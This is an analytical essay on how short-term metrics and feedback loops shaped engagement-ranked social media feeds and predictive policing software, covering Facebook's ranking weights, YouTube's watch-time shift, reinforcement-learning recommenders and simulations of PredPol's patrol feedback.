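In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method on Netflix's personalization algorithms. Predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of direct measurement about 95% of the time. Of the changes predicted to be beneficial, 79% also looked beneficial after 63 days. The predictions identified 65% of the changes that proved beneficial, and none of the changes predicted to be beneficial proved significantly harmful.

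The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched that 79%. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including 14 that the engineers had already observed. And a formula trained on two months of data can't detect an effect that takes a year to develop, as it did at Pandora.

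Companies still have a good reason to prefer short tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month tests, but could run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the supply of good ideas doesn't run out.

Surrogates can fail because exposure continues after measurement ends, and people may tire in month four of something they tolerated in week one. They can also fail because the historical relationship isn't causal. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily both in their first week and six months later, so the formula may wrongly treat early use as a cause of later use. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) shows that this problem can remain even when engineers assign the change itself at random. At Pandora, analysis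 of ordinary records suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

Occasionally a short test is wrong even about the direction of an effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users for whom the company turned off some of the feed's quality filters, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The workshop's participants, who have seen far more tests than outsiders have, considered such reversals rare and thought that published accounts exaggerate them because they are interesting. But they also said that few platforms have many long experiments, and that checks on surrogates often have too little data to detect a failure.

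Google, Pandora and LinkedIn were looking for their own losses in clicks, listening or revenue. Harm to a user's sleep or political judgment affects the terms in the revenue formula only if it also changes how often that person visits or clicks, so a company has much less reason to pay for a long study of it. Facebook kept its holdout to check that its systems were working. A survey used the holdout to study how much ads harmed users only in 2022, nine years after the holdout began.

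## Engagement-ranked feeds, 2012–2026: what was optimized and what insiders reported

Facebook and Twitter at first showed posts in roughly chronological order, but later switched to ranking them by predicted engagement, which means measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and watch time. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that engagement appeals to companies because they can measure it immediately. A company learns at once whether someone clicked, commented or scrolled past a post, but has no good way to measure how showing that post affects whether the person will still value the service next year.

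### How software ranks a feed

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three people who were then managers at Facebook, describes how the company ranks posts. More than a thousand posts may be waiting for each person who opens the app. After some checks for harmful content, a simple model narrows them to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the person is to like, comment on or share each one. The system combines these predictions into a score and sorts the posts by it. A last pass mixes the types of content so that the user doesn't get one video after another.

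The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is that action's weight, the number of points it earns. Software estimates the probabilities from past behavior, but people at the company choose the weights.

Suppose a user's feed could show either a friend's running video or a newspaper article first. The table shows how many actions the models predict per 1,000 viewings. A like earns 1 point and a reshare 5.

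| | Likes | Reshares | Comments | Points if a comment earns 5 | Points if a comment earns 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 20 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 55 |
| Article | 6 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 101 |

The order reverses once a comment is worth more than 7 points, even though the posts and the user are the same. The article gets the same score whether the commenters thank the journalist or insult each other.

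The predictions are poor for any one person. Narayanan notes that on most platforms, a user has less than a 1% chance of engaging with a recommended post. But the predictions are accurate in aggregate, so changing the weights can shift what millions of people see even if nobody can predict the effect on a particular user.

Companies rarely publish the weights in their ranking formulas. Twitter became the first major platform to do so in March 2023, according to Narayanan's second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A former Facebook data scientist, cited by New York University's research center CSMaP, read the figures as counting a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. The formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet as uninteresting. PPC Land reported that the company, now called X,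 released the code for a new version in January 2026, built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions (X, 2026).

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In early 2011, the team responsible for YouTube's recommendations was training its software to maximize clicks, and the number of views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how the team then noticed that users were often hopping quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones. The metric counted every click as a success, even when the video did not deliver what its title promised. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by YouTube, gives the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match but clicks on one video after another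 of people talking about the match in their bedrooms.

In 2012, YouTube began optimizing for watch time instead of clicks. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explained that YouTube would favor videos that led people to watch more of the next video and of those after it. This extended the horizon from one click to a session. YouTube made the change to suggested videos in March and to search results later. Views fell by 20% immediately, while total viewing time rose.

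Some video makers had already adapted by making shorter videos, hoping more viewers would reach the end, and others were making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that their tactics might backfire. By 2012, a large platform had seen producers change their work to suit a ranking objective and had written publicly about it.

Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube believed watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In its 2021 post, YouTube conceded that people sometimes regret the time they spend watching. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and engineers test it on answers kept out of its training. Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's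 Beaupré describing this concept of satisfaction in 2025, when clicks and watch time still mattered.

The surveys improved the measure of success but didn't necessarily extend the time horizon, since each rating concerns a single video. They also can't detect harm that the viewer doesn't mind. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and similar topics, it therefore uses human evaluators' judgments to train models that demote "borderline content", videos that come close to breaking its rules.

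YouTube began these demotions in 2019 and reports that they cut by 70% the time US viewers spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. It also reports that an earlier decision to demote tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube published both figures without much detail about its method. If the second is right, the company had been losing viewing time by promoting sensational videos. Facebook found a similar effect when it turned off its clickbait filter for two years. This suggests that some harmful ranking is simply a mistake about what keeps people watching, which gives a company a reason to fix it, but only if a test runs long enough to reveal the loss.

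### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a short formula called EdgeRank, which multiplied a score for the user's closeness to the author by a hand-set weight for the type of post and favored newer posts. Machine learning later replaced the formula, but better predictions weren't stopping a decline in user activity in 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout that year. Posts in which people shared their own news had been declining for longer. Facebook's teams never established why, but suspected that professionally made content, especially video, was crowding out posts from friends.

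In May 2018, a Facebook employee argued in a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" that ranking gradually leads people to share less about their lives. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, summarizes the argument that when software hides dull posts, accepting another distant acquaintance as a friend has no downside. People accumulate such friends, and they share less as the audience for each post grows less intimate. The same employee noted that usage dropped immediately whenever Facebook turned ranking off. If the argument is right, each improvement in ranking would look good in a short test and contribute to a decline over several years. But this was one employee's view, and colleagues disagreed in the comments.

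On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that it would prioritize "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. According to internal memos, an earlier drop in engagement was another motive.

Staff had little more than a month to choose weights for the new metric. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on the same leak, reports that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback felt meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A comment, message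 or reshare that counted as significant, for example because it had at least five different words, was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for closeness, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Staff used these points to measure how well the feed was working. Narayanan, who reconstructed the ranking formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public statements, concludes that the feed also used them as weights on predicted actions. In the example above, a factor of 0.3 would cut the article's 101 points to about 30 and put the friend's video first again. The factor was a deliberate check on engagement, which Narayanan sees as an attempt to trade some immediate activity for long-term satisfaction that the system couldn't measure.

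Facebook tested three versions on a subset of users before the launch, and by its own measures the change worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. However, Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. The benefits varied by country and didn't last. In April 2018 the company found that the metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by early 2019 its ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased visits.

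### What Facebook's staff wrote afterwards

Facebook's researchers surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many felt their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that divisive posts were spreading while his company's other work struggled. One BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing it or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

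In a November 2018 memo on whether Facebook rewarded outrage, the author found that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The author predicted that some publishers would exploit this, and compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value isn't worth the long-term harm.

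Political parties told Facebook that they were already adapting to the ranking change. In an April 2019 report by two company researchers, one Polish party's media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of it. Spanish parties said they were trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the platform.

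Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. One target was downstream MSI, a component that promoted posts the system predicted people would comment on or share further along a chain of reshares.

| Proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Remove the downstream boost for civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020, after tests in which less false content spread |
| Remove it for other posts too | Zuckerberg was open to a test in April 2020, but not to a launch that materially reduced MSI |
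| Give less weight to reshares | Cut to 1.5 points by the first half of 2020 |
| Give less weight to the "angry" reaction | Cut from 5 points to 1.5, then to zero in a change planned for October 2020 |
| Demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world" | Adopted in a weaker form, because the first version made people open the app less often |

The company did act on some of its staff's findings, but it usually treated lost engagement as a reason to limit a fix. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Hagey and Horwitz describe this as similar to a change that Zuckerberg had declined to make broadly more than a year earlier.

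Narayanan suspects that one of the fixes also backfired. The 2020 weights cut the value of a reshare but left comments worth far more than any other action, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. He presents this as a possibility because few of the leaked documents date from after the change.

Facebook disputed the conclusions that journalists drew from the leak. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family on Facebook was better for well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team working to limit the damage. In an October 2021 Associated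 Press report carried by Fortune, the company objected that a curated selection from millions of documents couldn't support fair conclusions, and said it had invested $13 billion in safety.

### How much the documents prove

The objection about selection is reasonable, and the findings vary greatly in strength. The best evidence concerns the downstream boost. When Facebook changed this part of the ranking formula in a test, less false content spread. If it assigned users to the test at random, as companies usually do, the boost was helping to spread falsehoods.

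The November 2018 memo reports only a correlation. An upsetting news story may attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other.

The parties' reports are fairly good evidence that the incentive existed and that some people responded to it. Parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and admitting that they had changed their message to get more attention didn't flatter them. But they were describing their own behavior, and a politician who has turned negative benefits from blaming an algorithm. Peretti also had an interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. The parties' reports can't show how much of the total change in political language the incentive caused.

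Hagey and Horwitz cite a digital security firm's finding from Spain that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook introduced the new ranking during that period, but Spain was also dealing with the aftermath of a constitutional crisis, so the rise is difficult to attribute to the ranking.

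Facebook's usual experiments couldn't have measured how publishers would respond to a new ranking. When only 1% of users see it, a publisher has little reason to change what it writes. Once everyone sees it, publishers adapt, and their angrier posts are available to both the test and control groups in any later experiment. The three tests before the launch could therefore measure how people reacted to existing posts, but not which posts publishers and parties would create a year later. Facebook could have measured publishers' response by introducing the ranking in some countries or language communities before others and comparing what publishers in each produced.

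None of this evidence concerns lasting changes in users' opinions, which researchers have since studied with randomized experiments.

### Reinforcement learning for long-term engagement

Weights set by hand are guesses about which immediate actions lead people to keep using a service. Other companies have tried to learn this connection from data. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a 2023 paper from Spotify, states that recommenders are "almost invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics", partly because a delayed outcome is hard to attribute to one recommendation.

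Reinforcement learning offers a way to do so, because it gives each action credit for the discounted rewards that follow. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for product feeds at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The system's reward after each recommendation could combine the number of clicks, the number of items the user scrolled through, and a term β/v, where v is the time until the next visit and β is a constant. A return after 12 hours therefore adds four times as much to the reward through this term as a return after 48 hours. The system estimates the total of present and future rewards for each item it could show and picks the item with the highest total.

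*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies the approach to short videos. It rewards play time, likes, comments and shares, weighting each by how strongly it is related to the time users later spend in the app. Spotify's engineers built their podcast recommender on the hypothesis that people stay satisfied when they form a habit of listening to a particular show. They estimated how one recommendation would change a user's later listening if the rest of the system stayed the same.

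A feed system trained on old records has a version of the lender's problem, because the records contain reactions only to items that were shown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the previous system had shown the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner trained on those records without correction chooses each item in proportion to its value multiplied by its past exposure. It favors mid-value items and picks the best one only about 4.5% of the time. Giving more weight to records of rarely shown items corrects the error if the old system showed every item at least occasionally.

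The measured gains have been modest. The survey reports that live tests of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender changed watch time by less than 1%, although even that is a lot of viewing on a service of that size. The "long term" can also be as short as a single session, as in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which maximizes the discounted reward within that span. Its recommender did modestly worse than conventionally trained ones on standard retrieval tests, which check how many target items appear among a system's top 100 picks. It did better when the researchers used old records to estimate the reward each system would earn. But the estimates of its average reward ranged from 0.54 to 1.47 depending on the method, against 0.59 for the system already in use, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

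Extending the horizon also doesn't fix a poor objective. The return-time reward is the same whether users come back out of interest or out of a habit they would like to break. A longer horizon may even add a risk, because training a recommender on next week's visits rewards it for making users more habitual or predictable, which myopic training does not do. This can also happen with a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead, if the quantity it maximizes is itself an estimate of later behavior.

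### What critics had predicted

Public warnings about personalized media came before all of these systems. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people would use the internet to filter out topics and opinions they didn't want. He predicted fewer chance encounters with other views and fewer experiences shared by a whole society. He also expected like-minded groups to become more extreme as their members talked mainly to each other, which psychologists call group polarization. His main concern was filtering that people chose for themselves.

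In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser applied the concern to filtering by companies. He had noticed that links from his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberals. He predicted that personalization would isolate people in separate worlds of information without their knowledge or consent. In a talk that year, he added that filters based mainly on what people click first would favor easy, tempting material over what people might want on reflection.

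Pariser was right about clicks, and YouTube's engineers reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. The central prediction in both books fits the Facebook documents less well. BuzzFeed's list spread partly because people who disliked it came to argue, so exposure to opponents added to its reach. Facebook staff also reported that publishers and political parties had changed what they produced, which neither book had made its main warning.

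YouTube's experience with video makers in 2012 was a closer precedent. From it, Facebook could have predicted that publishers would probably pursue comments once comments earned 30 points. Predicting that they would do so with outrage required a further judgment about what makes people comment, and predicting how far political parties would go was harder still. Hagey and Horwitz quote a former employee, James Barnes, who thought the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. That is a fair defense of the launch in January 2018, but a weaker one of decisions in 2020, when Facebook had its own staff's reports and tests.

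The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse, elections and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks, and submit to independent audits. The obligation has applied since 2023, so it did not cover the 2018 change, but a platform planning a similar change today would have to assess in advance how publishers might respond.

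## Predictive policing, 2011–2026: patrols that generate their own data

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime is most likely, and police commanders use the forecasts to decide where the next shift will patrol. Officers record some of the crimes they find there, and those records can feed into the next forecast. The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described this kind of feedback loop in 2007, four years before Los Angeles began testing PredPol, the best-known product. Critics of police forecasting proved more accurate than critics of personalized feeds.

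### Harcourt's ratchet argument

Police who use profiling pay more attention to a group because they expect to find more offenders in it. In *The Ratchet Effect*, a chapter of his book *Against Prediction*, Harcourt (2007) argued that profiling causes a harm that people overlook. He defined the ratchet effect as a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine). The mismatch is between the people who commit crimes and the people police arrest or courts convict and imprison.

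Suppose two groups are the same size and one commits 55% of the offenses. Police divide their searches equally in the first year, so 55% of the people they arrest come from that group. From then on, they divide searches according to the previous year's arrests. In the second year, the group receives 55% of the searches and makes up 60% of the arrests. The ratio between the two groups' arrests is multiplied by 55/45 each year, so the group's share reaches 73% in the fifth year and 88% in the tenth, although it still commits 55% of the offenses. The police correctly identify which group offends more, but increasingly overestimate the difference. If the groups offended equally, this rule would preserve the initial split in arrests, so an old bias would persist without growing.

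The book's other mathematical argument, as Shalizi explains it in his 2007 review *Harcourt contra divinationem*, is that profiling can raise total crime even as more searches succeed. Police who watch a minority more closely have less time to watch the majority, whose members may be more sensitive to the risk of getting caught. Shalizi adds that nobody knew how strongly crime responds to policing, so in any controversial case there was no reason to think profiling helped. Harcourt wanted police to stop trying to predict, not to return to officers' intuitions, which outsiders can't scrutinize.

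### PredPol's aftershock model

PredPol forecasts where crime will happen rather than assessing individuals. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) traces it to research that the US military funded at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the hope of forecasting insurgent attacks. Two of the researchers, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler, turned the work into a company in January 2012.

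The model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It divides a city into small squares and estimates the crime rate in square r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the square's background rate, and the sum is over all past crimes in the square, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each crime is expected to trigger θ further crimes, and the added risk decays at rate ω. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.03 expected crimes a day at first, about half that after a week, and 0.3 in total. The software ranks the squares by λ, and police patrol those at the top. The ranking doesn't account for how today's patrols will affect next year's records, so PredPol is a short-horizon optimizer.

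PredPol's model uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The Markup (2021) reports the company's claim that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems. But the database includes both reported incidents, which residents call in to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers see on patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that PredPol forecasts where incidents will be recorded, which isn't the same as where crime will happen.

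The incidents police discover depend heavily on where and how they look. Isaac cites research showing that arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy. Such arrests by the housing police rose from none to 3,769 over the same period. Software trained on these records would have learned much more about the new strategy than about where people smoked marijuana.

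### The Oakland simulation

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because its location can also be estimated from health surveys. They estimated how many drug users lived in each 150-meter square of the city by combining a 2011 national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the census.

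By this estimate, drug use was widespread, but recorded drug crime was concentrated around West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm's forecasts followed the police records. Isaac reports that the software would have targeted Black residents for patrols at about twice the rate of White residents, and other racial groups at about 1.5 times the White rate.

That disparity comes from the starting data and doesn't require a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac reran the algorithm with an added 20% chance each day that officers would discover extra crime in a targeted square. The model's predictions then increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it had already chosen.

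HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) acknowledges that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends this assumption as a reasonable approximation because about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and most drug use happens indoors. Critics also objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied that the problem affects any model trained on unrepresentative records. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offenses the company could predict.

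Lum also notes that the second result doesn't depend on the map of drug users. It does depend on the assumed 20%. The simulation shows that the algorithm amplifies extra discoveries, but not how many extra discoveries real patrols make. The Markup notes that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign and colleagues modeled the loop as draws from an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, they add another ball of that color. Ideally, the officer would learn to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

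Suppose first that the areas have equal crime rates, so the correct share of patrols in A is 50%. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, A's long-run share is random, with a Beta(a, b) distribution, and the process does not correct toward 50%. When the history is short, the split is largely arbitrary. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely, and with six red and four black, there is a 95% chance that A's share settles between about 30% and 86%. With 600 and 400, the range is 57% to 63%, so a long history largely preserves the imbalance the police started with.

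With unequal rates the outcome is no longer random. If x is A's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B and the urn is evenly split, this formula gives 47.6%, which is A's share of the crime. But the new balls make the officer visit A a little less often, which lowers the formula's result. Whenever both colors are present, the result is less than x, so A's share tends to keep falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B.

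The proof concerns the long-run limit, which the urn can take extremely long to approach. If chance is ignored and the urn starts evenly split, B's record count must multiply by 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, before B receives 90% of the patrols. The urn changes slowly because it keeps every past record, so each new incident has less effect on the split. If police allocated patrols using only the previous year's discoveries, as in the ratchet example, B would reach 90% in 23 years.

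PredPol also uses a limited history of incidents, so Ensign and colleagues simulated urns in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used estimated drug-use rates for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. The rates were 3.69 and 2.82 a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with the higher rate. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there converged to 100%.

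### Mixing discoveries with residents' reports

Police databases also contain reported incidents, which arrive whether or not an officer visits. Let w_d be the weight on discovered incidents and w_r the weight on reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. On an average day, the new records are

for A: w_rλ_A + x·w_dλ_A

for B: w_rλ_B + (1 − x)·w_dλ_B

The urn settles when A's share of these new records equals x. If the true rates are 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, A should receive a third of the patrols. With equal weights, its share settles at x = 2 − √3, or 26.8%. At that split, A gains 0.063 weighted records a day and B gains 0.173, so A's share stays the same. With 90% of the weight on discovered incidents, A's share settles at 8.9%.

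| Weight on discovered incidents | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 20% | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| none (correct share) | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 26.8% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 37.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Residents' reports therefore prevent a complete runaway but leave a lasting error, which grows as discoveries get more weight. The right-hand column shows that when the areas are nearly equal and reports carry half the weight, A loses only about one percentage point. The most dramatic result, total concentration, occurs only when a force relies on discoveries alone, which is closer to how police learn of drug offenses than of burglaries.

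Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that anyone can apply to the records without changing the software. If police spend 90% of their patrols in area A and 10% in area B, an analyst keeps a random 10% of the incidents they discover in A and a random 90% of those they discover in B. If x is the share of patrols in A, and λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates, new records accumulate at the rate x × λ_A × (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) × λ_B × x for B. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so the ratio of new records matches the ratio of the true crime rates. Incidents reported by residents don't need this thinning.

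The corrected urns approached the right split in simulation. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's inputs in 300 simulated year-long runs, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. The forecasts were still noisy, partly because the correction discards data. If two areas have equal crime but patrols are split 90/10, it discards 82% of the discovered incidents.

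The correction assumes that discovered and reported incidents both track true crime, and that patrols don't change how much crime there is. It also requires every area to have some chance of a visit. This holds in the urn model, but police who patrol only the highest-ranked squares may never visit the others, just as a lender may never lend to some applicants.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

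Three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested the software at various times between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time to spare. Either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, drew the map, and the officers didn't know which. The patrols were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims.

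*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days, and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested (p = 0.70, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but their racial mix didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.40). The algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Relative to reported crime, arrests in the boxes were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, they were lower on algorithm days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on analyst days.

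This is useful evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst with an algorithm, though two of the paper's three authors had founded PredPol. It can't settle the long-run question, because algorithm days and analyst days drew on the same records. If a patrol on an algorithm day produced extra records in one neighborhood, the analyst could use them the next morning too. Any gradual drift would have affected both groups and left no difference between them. For a similar reason, Facebook's experiments couldn't detect changes in what publishers produced.

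The trial also lasted less than eight months in each division, and its inputs were reported crimes, for which the urn model predicts a weaker feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also say pessimism may be warranted if a police force switches its inputs to arrests or to offenses that officers can choose to ignore.

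Isaac disputed their finding. He calculated that arrests of Black people inside the boxes in the Southwest division were 122% higher on algorithm days, and he found significant racial differences after converting arrests to rates per 100,000 residents. But the same people lived there on both kinds of day, so dividing by population can't change the ratio of arrests between them, and the test he used is designed for counts, not rates. His comparison of arrests before and after deployment is also inconsistent. He reports the same increase for Black residents in two divisions, from 427 to 644 monthly arrests per 100,000, but describes it as 47.5% in one and 55.5% in the other.

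In his breakdown of the charges, quality-of-life offenses, such as loitering and drug possession, made up 35% to 41% of arrests in the three divisions during the trial. These figures cover whole divisions, not just the boxes, but they indicate how many discretionary arrests a force could add to its forecasts. Some forces did add more types of offense. Isaac quotes an account by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil that police in the English county of Kent included nuisance crimes when they tried PredPol in 2013.

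### When victims don't call the police

Using only residents' crime reports weakens the feedback loop, but reporting rates vary from place to place. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. They generated artificial crimes, removed some so that the rest matched each district's victimization rate, and then removed more to match the rate at which victims there report crime.

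They tried an aftershock model like PredPol's and a simple moving average. Both placed fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime, regardless of how much crime occurred there. The simulation contained no patrols, so this bias arose without feedback. It would leave residents of those districts with too little police protection, the opposite of the harm in Oakland.

Reporting may also respond to policing, which would make it part of the loop. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larceny. He also cites an estimate that minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. The urn model leaves out both possible effects.

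### The Baltimore simulation

Most criticism of PredPol compared it with an ideal division of patrols. In practice, the alternative is often hot-spot policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the areas where those crimes are most concentrated. Semsar and colleagues compared the two methods using Baltimore's crime records.

They simulated 300 days from January 1, 2019, using PredPol for predictive policing and two versions of kernel density estimation, a standard smoothing method, for hot-spot policing. The short-memory version used one month of crimes, and the long-memory version began with a year of them. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so three officers had an 87.5% chance. The next day's forecast used the crimes detected so far and, in half of the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports.

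The simulation had eight settings, one for each combination of 40 or 400 officers, forecasts with or without residents' reports, and all crimes or aggravated assaults only. Semsar and colleagues ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that police detected. They measured fairness by how evenly patrols were spread across neighborhoods, and by the gap between mostly Black and mostly White neighborhoods. They calculated both fairness measures for patrols alone and for patrols relative to crime.

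PredPol did better than hot-spot policing on average. It was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and the most even across neighborhoods in six. It had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five settings and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. But its advantage shrank over time. PredPol was the most accurate in four settings on the first day, while the long-memory map was the most accurate in six on the last day. PredPol's fairness also deteriorated in more settings and, by most measures, faster.

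| Settings out of eight in which the gap widened | PredPol | Short-memory map | Long-memory map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between racial groups, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between racial groups, patrols alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The racial direction of the drift depended on which crimes PredPol used. When it used only aggravated assaults, it increasingly favored sending patrols to Black neighborhoods. When it used all crimes, it shifted toward White neighborhoods in most settings, and the places it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White, as well as Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighborhood. In every setting where the racial gap narrowed, patrols had started concentrated in one group's neighborhoods and were moving toward the other's. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer run might have opened a gap in the opposite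 direction.

These results make it harder to blame predictive software alone, because hot-spot policing has a similar loop. They are weaker evidence of how fast the loop works. The real crime data changed with the seasons, and none of the eight settings removed the feedback for comparison, so part of the measured trend may reflect changes in crime between January and October. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days because longer runs would have worsened this problem.

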